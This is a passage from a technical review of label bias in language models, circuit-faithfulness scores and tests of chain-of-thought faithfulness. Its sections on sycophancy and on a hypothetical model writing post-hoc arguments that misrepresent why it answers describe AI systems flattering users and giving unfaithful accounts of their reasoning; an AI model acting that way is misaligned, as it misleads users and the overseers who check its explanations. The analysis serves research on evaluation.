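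Smaller changes to a prompt can also reverse which answer a model favours. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling and colleagues tested models on True/False/Unknown problems, half of which had Unknown as the correct answer. When the prompt defined each label, GPT-4o got 63% of the True and False items right and 27% of the Unknown ones. Without the definitions, it got 12% and 70%. Neither pattern fits the even split in the gold labels.

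### Common words and familiar conclusions

A model might favour an answer because the word is common in the text it learned from. Hasan and colleagues describe research from 2021 that found this effect. The research also found that models favoured the label that most of the examples in a prompt had and the label of the last example.

Bhatt and Ivanova provide some evidence against word frequency as the main cause. They estimated a model's average score for each answer on a small set of questions and subtracted it from the scores on the rest. If the preference came mainly from how common "No" is in training text, the same correction should work for a given model on any set of questions. But corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only 22% of cases when applied to a different dataset, and in only 10% when applied to a different prompt format. The frequency of "yes" also doesn't easily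 explain GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for accepting proposals, which appeared with every set of labels that Huang tried.

The frequency of words in the problem can matter too. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and a third large model on whether one statement follows from another. When the premise described something less common in text than the conclusion did, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an inference wrongly. Favouring such inferences often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints runs. But a premise can be rarer than a conclusion without implying it.

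The same paper found a second effect, which depends on how a model labels a conclusion when given no premise. The researchers first asked each model for that label (true, false or unknown), then replaced the original premises with random ones about the same people or things. In one original pair, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas". It doesn't follow from the new premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", since most residents of Texas are not politicians.

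The random premises almost never support the conclusions, so a model that reasons from the premise should reject nearly every pair. But the models more often accepted conclusions they already treated as true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* reports that wrong acceptances rose by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for the third model.

A model that accepted every conclusion would accept believed and unbelieved ones equally often, a ratio of 1, whereas a model that follows its beliefs changes its answer from item to item for reasons unrelated to the premise. The belief-following model can look like a good reasoner if the conclusions that follow from the premise also happen to be true in the world. When the labels went against their beliefs, some of the models did little better than guessing.

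When Han and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's wrong answers on FOLIO, only 5% showed the model using common sense as a shortcut, while about 65% came from failing to build an accurate chain of reasoning for a complex problem. Belief could in principle still contribute to the True answers, because FOLIO's problems mostly agree with real-world knowledge.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to think. One suggested cause is training on human feedback, which can reward a model for agreeing. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* distinguishes sycophancy from truth bias, which can occur even when the user has expressed no view. In its experiments, giving in to pressure from the user lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and reasoning models shifted under pressure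 about as much as the others. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found sycophancy in models of many sizes, and the effects were stronger on subjective questions than on objective ones. It also found that views attributed to an authority influenced models more than the user's own views did.

Sycophancy produces a lean towards True only if the user seems to favour True. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, the suggested answer that turned GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B into constant responders moved three larger models in the same direction, though less far:

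| | True and False items right | Unknown items right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 63% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, with suggestion | 21% | 93% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard prompt | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with suggestion | 19% | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard prompt | 37% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with suggestion | 5% | 98% | 51% |

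GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose by 12 points, even though its accuracy on True and False items fell by two-thirds. A researcher who saw only the overall score might conclude that the suggestion had helped the model reason.

Most logic tests do not include a user's opinion, so sycophancy is not an obvious explanation for the answer preferences seen on FOLIO or on Wang and Shi's questions. A model might treat the conclusion as something the user believes, but those results cannot show whether it does. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* describes the poor results of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and R1 on deceptive statements as sycophantic, but a general tendency to believe statements would produce the same results. To tell this tendency apart from sycophancy, a researcher would have to change the user's apparent view while keeping the statement the same.

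### Labels in examples and training data

Examples in a prompt can change which answers a model gives without making it better at the task. When Ling and colleagues added a worked example, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 21% to 99% on True and False items but fell from 76% to below 1% on Unknown ones. Its overall accuracy rose only from 48.75% to 50%. Llama-3.1-8B shifted in the same direction, and its accuracy fell from 52% to 46%.

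In another test, however, Ling and colleagues started with one example of each label and then removed the Unknown example. The models answered Unknown more often, so models do not simply copy the labels in the examples.

Training data can also connect labels to the wording of conclusions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports a test in which three language models wrote conclusions that followed from a premise, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the conclusion alone. It was right 86% to 96% of the time, so the wording must have revealed the labels. A model that learned from such data could do well without learning to infer, though the paper cites earlier evidence that models trained on this kind of task still use the premise.

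Some researchers think the preference for "True" comes from *instruction tuning*, the later training stage in which a model learns to follow requests. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) showed models images with plainly false statements. Two instruction-tuned models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat, called 78% and 75% of the statements true. Two models that only score how well a text matches an image made this mistake 12% and 8% of the time. Thube attributes the difference to training that rewards agreeableness, but the two kinds of model also differ in design and in how they answer.

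Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning better because it pairs base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions usually had a weaker preference for one answer. This shows that instruction tuning doesn't always strengthen such a preference, but it doesn't rule out Thube's explanation for images, because the questions were text-only and the models mostly favoured No. The belief effect doesn't require instruction tuning, since it appeared in LLaMA-65B, which was not instruction-tuned.

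### When favouring the commoner answer is rational

A model can sensibly favour one answer if that answer is correct more often. If 90% of items are True, the odds of True are 9 to 1 before the model reads an item. If it then finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear in a False item as in a True one, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and True is still the better answer. On a test with equal numbers of True and False items, the same evidence would make False the better answer.

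This defence does not apply to Wang and Shi's questions or to Bhatt and Ivanova's, because both sets had equal numbers of each label. It is also weaker for tests of deduction, where the premises determine the answer. Once a model has deduced that Fae is a carnivore, and so not herbivorous, the base rate is irrelevant. The base rate should affect only the answers the model cannot deduce, and it justifies a constant answer only if the model never finds evidence strong enough to outweigh it.

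A model's preference for one answer can also match the base rate by accident. In the German part of Braun's study, only 37 of 755 contract clauses were labelled void. When asked whether each clause was void, Llama-3.1-8B answered No 721 times and was 92% accurate. When it had to choose between "void" and "valid", it chose "void" for 444 of the same clauses, and its accuracy was 43%. The base rate was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why the model favoured "valid" in one and "void" in the other.

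The 92% was also a poor result, because always answering No would have scored 95% and the model found only 4 of the 37 void clauses. Even a preference for one answer that maximizes accuracy would be wrong for a consumer lawyer if missing a void clause is much worse than checking a valid one. The odds calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) offers a similar defence of relying on beliefs. It argues that a model's belief in a conclusion does harm only when the model does not also believe the premise. If the premise is true, whether the conclusion is true is a useful guide to whether it follows from the premise, and the paper uses this to improve models' accuracy.

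Whether the statements are true is a more reliable guide to invalid inferences than to valid ones. An inference from a true premise to a false conclusion is always invalid, but two true statements may have no logical connection. For example, George Bush lived in Texas and was a politician from Texas, yet the first fact does not imply the second. A model that accepts this inference because both statements are true makes the mistake that the random premises were designed to detect.

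## Circuit faithfulness: when part of a network reproduces the bias

Studies of label bias record only the answers that models give. Other researchers look inside a network for the circuit, the part of the network that produces those answers. They judge it by circuit faithfulness, which is how closely its output matches the whole network's. If a network mostly answers True because it is biased toward that label, a circuit that reproduces only the bias can score highly.

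### Finding a circuit

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI with only 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each word separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. The network uses the final total to calculate a raw score, or *logit*, for each word that could come next.

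A circuit consists of some of these components and the connections between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described one of the best-known examples in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave unfinished sentences about two people to GPT-2 small. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which is positive when the network favours the right name. It averaged 3.56.

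To find the heads responsible, they used a method they called *path patching*:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record every head's output.
2. Do the same for a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which has no single right answer.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace what one head sends along one path, such as its direct route to the logits, with what it sent in the unrelated sentence.
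4. Measure the change in the logit difference. A large fall means that the network relied on what that head sent along that path.

Wang and colleagues started with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

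To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it. *Zero ablation* sets the outside components' outputs to zero. *Mean ablation*, which Wang and colleagues used, replaces each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name is right, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

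### The gap and the ratio

If M is the average logit difference of the whole network and C is that of the circuit, the two usual faithfulness scores are:

gap = |M − C|

ratio = C / M

A perfectly faithful circuit has a gap of 0 and a ratio of 100%. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 and a ratio of 87% for the 26 heads.

Both scores compare the circuit's output with the network's, not with the correct answer. The gold label only determines which logit is subtracted from which, so a circuit that makes the same mistakes as the network, by the same margins, gets a perfect score. Researchers sometimes want this. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied GPT-2 small's tendency to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". They used the stereotyped pronoun as the target answer, so a circuit was faithful if it reproduced the stereotype.

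A positive logit difference is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it compares only two words. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%, perhaps because it counts correct answers more strictly. On a True/False test, a network can also score "true" above "false" while scoring some other word above both.

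A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the network uses. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main heads that copy names to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, even though it was less complete.

### How GPT-2 small handles "true" and "false"

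Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, applied these methods to prompts about truth values. They used three main types, with 500 prompts for each:

| Type | Example | Right next word | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Statement P is true. Statement Q matches statement P. Statement Q is | true | 1.8575 |
| Opposite | Statement P and statement Q are opposites. Statement P is true. Statement Q is | false | 1.2123 |
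| Complex | Statement P is true. Statement Q matches statement P. Statement R is false. Statement Q is | true | 1.3105 |

Other prompts swap "true" and "false" or use different letters. A logit difference of 1.8575 makes the right word about 6.4 times as likely as the wrong one, and a difference of 1.2123 makes it about 3.4 times as likely. These differences are averages, so the wrong word may still be more likely on some prompts, even if the right word is strongly favored on others.

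For simple prompts, Saraipour and Zhang found a few attention heads in the later layers that attend to the truth value in the prompt and raise its logit. A circuit made of only these heads had an average logit difference of 1.9286, which is 0.07 higher than the whole network's, or 104% of it. The heads do little more than copy, which is enough here because the prompt contains only one truth value and the correct answer repeats it.

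Opposite prompts require the truth value that does not appear in the prompt. A different group of heads lowers the logit of the one that does appear, and MLPs then help to raise the other. Switching off one of these heads, the seventh in layer 10 by the paper's numbering, improved the network's results on simple prompts. Saraipour and Zhang write that the circuit for opposite prompts recovers about 85% of the network's performance. In their appendix, however, the circuit averages 1.3136 and the network averages 1.2632, also a ratio of 104%.

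GPT-2 small negates "true" more reliably than "false". When an opposite prompt contains "true", it tends to answer "false" correctly, but when the prompt contains "false", it often wrongly repeats it. On these prompts, it therefore behaves somewhat like a model that always answers False.

How far it goes in that direction is unknown, because Saraipour and Zhang don't report accuracy, F1, separate averages for the two labels, or the number of prompts with each label. An average of 1.2123 is compatible with quite different accuracies. When Wang and colleagues altered their sentences so that both names appeared twice, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was almost the same, at 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time.

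Saraipour and Zhang also tested four larger models:

| | Simple prompts | Opposite prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.8575 | 1.2123 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1112 | 2.6114 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.0105 | 2.1098 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5322 | 1.5257 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | −0.4357 | −0.1807 |

All four models did worse than GPT-2 small on simple prompts, and LLaMA 3.2-1B on average scored the wrong word higher than the right one for both types of prompt. A circuit could still be very faithful to it. A hypothetical LLaMA circuit that averaged −0.40 on simple prompts would have a gap of 0.04 and a ratio of 92%, although both the circuit and the model would on average score the wrong word higher. Small differences can also change the ratio a lot when the model's average is close to zero. For GPT-2 XL on simple prompts, a circuit that averaged 0.1 more than the model would have a ratio of 190%.

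### How bias can cancel out or pass for skill

Suppose that a network's preference for "True" over "False" on each item is the sum of two parts. One part follows the logic: it adds *s* on True items and subtracts *s* on False items. The other is a constant bias *b* towards True, which does not depend on the item. With *y* = +1 for True items and *y* = −1 for False ones:

logit(True) − logit(False) = s·y + b

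The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, so on False items the subtraction runs the other way. Multiplying by *y* makes that change, and since *y*² is always 1:

logit difference = s + b·y

This is *s* + *b* on True items and *s* − *b* on False ones. The network gets an item right when the result is positive, so it gets both kinds right only if *s* is larger than the size of the bias. (The two quantities play roughly the parts of d′ and c in signal detection theory.) If π is the base rate, the average over the test is:

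average logit difference = s + (2π − 1)b

When half the items are True, 2π − 1 is 0 and the bias drops out of the average, but it still affects the answer to every item. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point:

| | s | b | Base rate | True items | False items | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, biased towards False | 1.2 | −2.3 | 50% | −1.1 | 3.5 | 1.20 | 50% |
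| Circuit with A's signal but no bias | 1.2 | 0 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 100% |
| Network B, biased towards True | 0.2 | 1.8 | 80% | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.28 | 80% |
| Circuit with only B's bias | 0 | 1.8 | 80% | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.08 | 80% |
| Circuit with only B's signal | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 100% |

Network A answers False to everything, but its average of 1.2 looks like moderate skill and is close to GPT-2 small's result on opposite prompts. The circuit below it answers every item correctly. The network and the circuit have the same average, so the gap is 0 and the ratio is 100%, even though they disagree on half of the items.

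When 80% of the items are True, the bias no longer cancels out. Network B answers True to everything and has an average of 1.28, of which 1.08 comes from the bias. A circuit that carries only the bias therefore scores 84% on faithfulness, while one that carries only the signal would score 16% even though it would get every item right. A researcher who chose circuits by this score would pick the bias-only circuit over the one that answers correctly.

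Mean ablation makes this mistake easier because it preserves whatever is constant across the reference prompts, including a constant bias towards True. If the contributions of the network's parts simply add up, as in this model, even an empty circuit would keep the bias and look 84% faithful to network B. Zero ablation would remove a bias that comes from the parts it switches off, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, since later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones.

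Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the sentences about Mary and John, zero ablation is appropriate if researchers want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation is appropriate if they take that behavior as given. On a True/False test, researchers must similarly choose whether the circuit has to account for the bias.

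Real networks are more complicated than this model, in which every item has the same signal, but some evidence suggests that the logic and the habit can come from different components. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that both have working mechanisms for negation. Both still often get negated prompts wrong, which the paper traces to certain attention heads in late layers that promote positive answers despite the negation. These heads emerge during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and pick up shortcuts such as which words tend to occur together.

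### Safeguards and their limits

Using equal numbers of True and False items stops a circuit with only a bias from looking faithful, because its average is then 0. But it also hides the network's own bias, as with network A. Separate results for the two labels reveal it. If the average logit difference is T on True items and F on False ones, then:

s = (T + F) / 2

b = (T − F) / 2

Reporting T and F for both the network and the circuit shows whether the circuit reproduces the signal, the bias or both.

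Even then, *b* measures a difference between labels, not its cause. GPT-2 small's trouble with opposite prompts that contain "false" could come from a general preference for the word "false" or from a failure to negate it. Results for each label on simple prompts would help to separate these explanations because, of the two, only a general preference would lower scores on simple prompts whose answer is "true". Saraipour and Zhang suspect a broader bias towards "false", partly because some heads also treat the two words differently on complex prompts, but they did not analyse it rigorously.

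Another safeguard is to compare individual answers. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) calls the usual ratio "soft" faithfulness and adds a "hard" version, which checks whether the circuit and the network choose the same next token on each item. The unbiased circuit for network A would have a soft score of 100% but a hard score of only 50%. But the circuit with only network B's bias would have a hard score of 100%, because both answer True every time. Hard faithfulness can detect disagreements that an average hides, but not mistakes that the circuit and the network share.

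The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a ratio for each sentence and averaged those. For network A and its unbiased circuit, the second method lowers the score instead. The ratio is −109% on True items and 34% on False ones, an average of −37%, compared with 100% by the first method. Miller and colleagues also found that the 26-head circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which had ratios of tens of thousands of percent. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

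Pairs of prompts that differ only in their logic can remove a constant bias from the score. Hanna and colleagues pair each input with a "corrupted" one that calls for a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet", for example, should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They run the circuit on the original input, feed everything outside it with activity from the corrupted input, and calculate:

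normalised faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (network − corrupted)

Here "corrupted" is the whole network's average when it reads the corrupted inputs but the researcher still scores it against the original answers.

On a True/False test, the corrupted prompt would reverse the gold label. In the s + b·y model, this reverses the signal but leaves the bias unchanged, so the corrupted average is −s + (2π − 1)b. Subtracting it removes the bias from the numerator and denominator, so the score becomes the share of the signal that the circuit carries. For network B, the corrupted average is 0.88. A circuit that carries none of the signal also averages 0.88, so its normalised score is 0, whereas its plain ratio would be 69%.

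The correction works only if the bias is the same in both prompts of a pair. It also becomes unstable when the signal is weak, because the denominator is 2*s*, which is only 0.4 for network B. Network B would still answer True to everything even if the score were perfect.

### Checking accuracy first

None of these scores replaces a check that the network can do the task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in computer code, looked for circuits only on sub-tasks where a model's accuracy was above zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* studies each model only on tasks where its accuracy is reasonable. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Luo and Dikkala (2025) trained a three-layer network solely on artificial problems in propositional logic and looked for circuits in a network that solves them.

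The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from Kim, Valentino and Freitas's *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-2 medium unfinished syllogisms such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" and compared the logits of "mortal" and "humans". When searching for the circuit, they replaced the words with letters so that knowledge of the world would not help the model.

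The circuit they found corrects an error. Early heads push the network towards repeating the first premise, which gives the wrong answer, "humans". Other heads detect that this term occurs in both premises, and a later head suppresses it, so the network gives the right answer. Kim and colleagues note that this is unlike the way a human expert would apply rules of inference.

They then tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. They called the circuit necessary if removing it lowered the logit difference, and sufficient if the circuit alone restored that difference.

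| Forms | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient | Average logit difference above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi, Disamis, Dimaris, Barbara | 67–84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Celarent, Fresison, Ferison | 53–59% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Darii | 43% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seven others | 4–24% | Two of seven | No | No |

The circuit passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency on every form where the network's accuracy was at least 60%. It also passed both on Darii, which the network got wrong more often than right. Like the gap and the ratio, these tests measure how much of the network's behaviour depends on the circuit, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

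Network B always answers True, yet its 80% accuracy would pass a 60% accuracy threshold. The threshold should therefore apply to the competence floor, the lower of the accuracies on the two labels, which is 0 for network B.

Kim and colleagues' test has no False items, but a network could still do well on it by following a fixed habit. In Barbara, the form of the example about men and mortality, the right answer is always the last word of the premises, so a network that only repeated that word would score 100%. As a partial check on this, they replaced the second occurrence of the shared term with a new letter, which breaks the argument but leaves the last word in place, and looked for the components that responded to the change.

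Filtering individual items is riskier than setting a threshold for the whole task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* used a task where the model has to give an end year later than a start year, and kept only the prompts it completed correctly. On a True/False test, the same filter would remove every False item from network B's results. Network B would average 2.0 on the remaining items, and a circuit with only the bias would average 1.8, so the circuit would look 90% faithful.

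A network may also fail one logic test and pass another that looks similar. Llama-3.2-1B had negative averages on both of Saraipour and Zhang's tasks but completed all of Kim and colleagues' letter syllogisms correctly.

Beliefs can also interfere. The circuit that Kim and colleagues found with letters was still necessary when they used real words, but it was not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond". They also changed the subject of each syllogism, which should not affect the answer. The average logit difference hardly changed with letters but fell by 0.66 with real words, although the effect varied widely between items. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads outside the circuit bring in knowledge of the world.

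### How specific and stable circuits are

A circuit that passes all these checks may still have little to do with logic in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and Boolean logic. For each task, they compared the damage from switching off its own circuit with the damage from switching off the other tasks' circuits.

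When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, a task's own circuit mattered only slightly more than other tasks' circuits, by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits built from individual neurons within the MLPs were far more specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from item to item. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one item's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the items.

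For Boolean logic, the task closest to a True/False test, switching off the circuit did little more harm than switching off a random set of components of the same size. The components that recur across logic items could therefore be ones that the network uses for almost everything, including producing a default answer. Li and Subramani point out that sharing components between tasks need not be a flaw, since reusable parts may help a model generalise. But such sharing does weaken the claim that a particular circuit is how the model reasons.

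The method used to find a circuit also affects which components the circuit includes. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found by two different methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

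The result also depends on the choice of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with others of the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with pairs of prompt sets that posed the same task in different ways, for example with active and passive sentences. Each set's circuit remained faithful on the other set in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did.

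The same paper shows that a faithful circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. A circuit for addition had a normalised faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A high faithfulness score on a whole True/False test could hide a similar mixture if the network handles "true" and "false" differently, as GPT-2 small seems to on opposite prompts.

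Research on negation in GPT-2 small shows that findings about a circuit can depend on the sentences used to test it. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "can" and "cannot", and measured how the negation changed the probability of a target word. The most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6, whereas the heads that Saraipour and Zhang found suppressing truth values were in layers 7 to 11. The tasks differ, so both results may be right. But when Al Mofael and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified, the network became less sensitive to negation on their own sentences and slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 pairs.

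## Faithfulness of written reasoning when the answer is fixed in advance

Measuring circuit faithfulness requires access to the inside of a network. The faithfulness of written reasoning is how far a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, and researchers usually measure it from text alone. They change the reasoning, the prompt or the question, for example, and check whether the answer changes too. If a model's answer never changes, researchers can learn little from these tests about whether its reasoning is faithful.

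Suppose a model always answers True but first writes an argument for that answer. In the example about Fae the cat, it correctly proves that Fae is not herbivorous. When the question is whether Fae *is* herbivorous, it writes that Fae is a cat, that cats sometimes eat grass and that Fae is therefore herbivorous. It would have answered True with any other argument, or with none. Five common tests of whether written reasoning is faithful give very different results for this model.

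### Five tests of the same model

*Early answering* measures whether a model needs its reasoning to reach its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its final answer near the start, the rest of the chain is probably *post-hoc* reasoning, written after the conclusion is settled. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used a simpler version that asks the question again and demands only the answer. The chain scores 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, so the always-True model scores 0 every time.

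A *consistency check* compares the answer with the conclusion of the reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a language model to identify which answer each part of an output supports. An output passes if the parts agree, or if a later part explains what was wrong with an earlier one. The always-True model's arguments all end in "True", so it passes every time. It would fail only if it proved that a statement was false and then answered "True".

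In a *hint test*, researchers ask a question with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. The always-True model never switches, so this share is undefined (0 divided by 0).

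The *contrary-argument* test also comes from *RFEval*. Han and colleagues inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue as if it had written the argument itself. A model counts as faithful on an item only if three conditions hold:

1. Its original output passes the consistency check.
2. Its output after the insertion also passes.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

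If an item's gold label is True, the flawed argument supports False, but the always-True model still answers True. The model fails whether its reasoning now ends in "False", which contradicts its answer, or still ends in "True", which means its conclusion hasn't changed. Items with the gold label False are not scored, because the flawed argument would support True and Han and colleagues score only arguments that oppose the model's original conclusion. On a balanced test, the model therefore gets 0% on half the items and no score on the other half.

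The *deletion* test starts from a model's own list of the input words that mattered most to its answer. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked those words and asked the question again. The share of answers that change is the *flip rate*, and a higher rate suggests that the model named words it used. The always-True model has a flip rate of 0% because its answer never changes. A list of words is a much simpler explanation than a chain of thought, but the reasoning behind the test applies to both.

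| Test | What researchers compare | Always-True model | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Answers with and without the reasoning | 0% differ | Unfaithful |
| Consistency check | The reasoning's conclusion and the answer | 100% agree | Fully faithful |
| Hint test | Hints mentioned and hints that changed the answer | 0 out of 0 | No score |
| Contrary argument | Outputs before and after the insertion | 0% of scored items pass | Unfaithful |
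| Deleting input words | Answers with and without the words | 0% differ | Unfaithful |

The results differ because the tests measure different things. Early answering and deletion measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning or on the input, and this model's answer depends on neither. The contrary-argument test measures both dependence and consistency. The consistency check compares two pieces of text without testing what caused either, and the hint test applies only to answers that have already changed.

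This model's reasoning is unfaithful because its arguments misrepresent why it answers True. But early answering would also classify reasoning as unfaithful when a constant responder openly states that it always answers True. It would do the same for a strong reasoner that can prove the statement about Fae without writing anything down, even if its written proof matches the steps it took internally. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. Their test measures whether a model needed to write out its reasoning, which is only indirect evidence of whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

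Accuracy also limits the early-answering score. Two different answers can't both be right, so every change of answer involves at least one error:

share of answers that change ≤ error rate without reasoning + error rate with reasoning

A model that is 95% accurate both ways can't score above 10%, however honest its reasoning is.

The contrary-argument test has a similar problem. A model fails by definition if it spots the planted flaw, explains it and keeps its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Han and colleagues found, however, that models more often failed because their output after the insertion was inconsistent, for example when they abandoned the planted argument without saying why.

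### Label bias in published scores

Fayyaz and colleagues ran the deletion test on real models with strong label preferences. In one of their datasets, e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, FEVER, it must decide whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. The table gives flip rates before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

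| | e-SNLI before | e-SNLI after | FEVER before | FEVER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, words it named | 1.0% | 16.3% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, all words | 0.0% | 68.7% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, words it named | 1.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, all words | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, words it named | 15.3% | 22.3% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, all words | 79.0% | 81.3% | 1.3% | 29.7% |

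Before fine-tuning, masking the words a model had named changed fewer than 2% of its answers in five of the six cases. Even masking the whole input changed almost none of Mistral's and Llama-2's answers. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute these low rates to label bias. On e-SNLI, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. All three models in the table scored close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing on that dataset.

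A strong preference for one label does not always produce a low flip rate. Llama-3 usually answered "entailment" on e-SNLI, but 79% of its answers changed when it had no text to read, so its preference must have depended on having some input.

The rates rose after fine-tuning because the answers began to depend on the input, so the rise doesn't show that the models had become better at explaining themselves. A comparison with randomly chosen words suggests they were still poor at it. On e-SNLI, masking random words changed 27% of the fine-tuned Mistral's answers and 28% of Llama-3's, more than masking the words they had named. Llama-2 was the only model for which masking the named words changed more answers than masking random ones (33% against 27%). The named words may have had less effect partly because models named too few words or words that weren't in the text.

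A low flip rate can also come from a model that uses its input well. On a third dataset, in which models infer a person's medical occupation from a short biography, fine-tuning lowered Mistral's flip rate from 19% to 9%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more of the clues in each biography, so it could keep its answer when some were masked.

Early answering has the same weakness. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) measured how often models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and counted a high rate as unfaithful. One of their models, Pythia DPO 70M, has only 70 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and almost always picked the same letter in multiple-choice tests.

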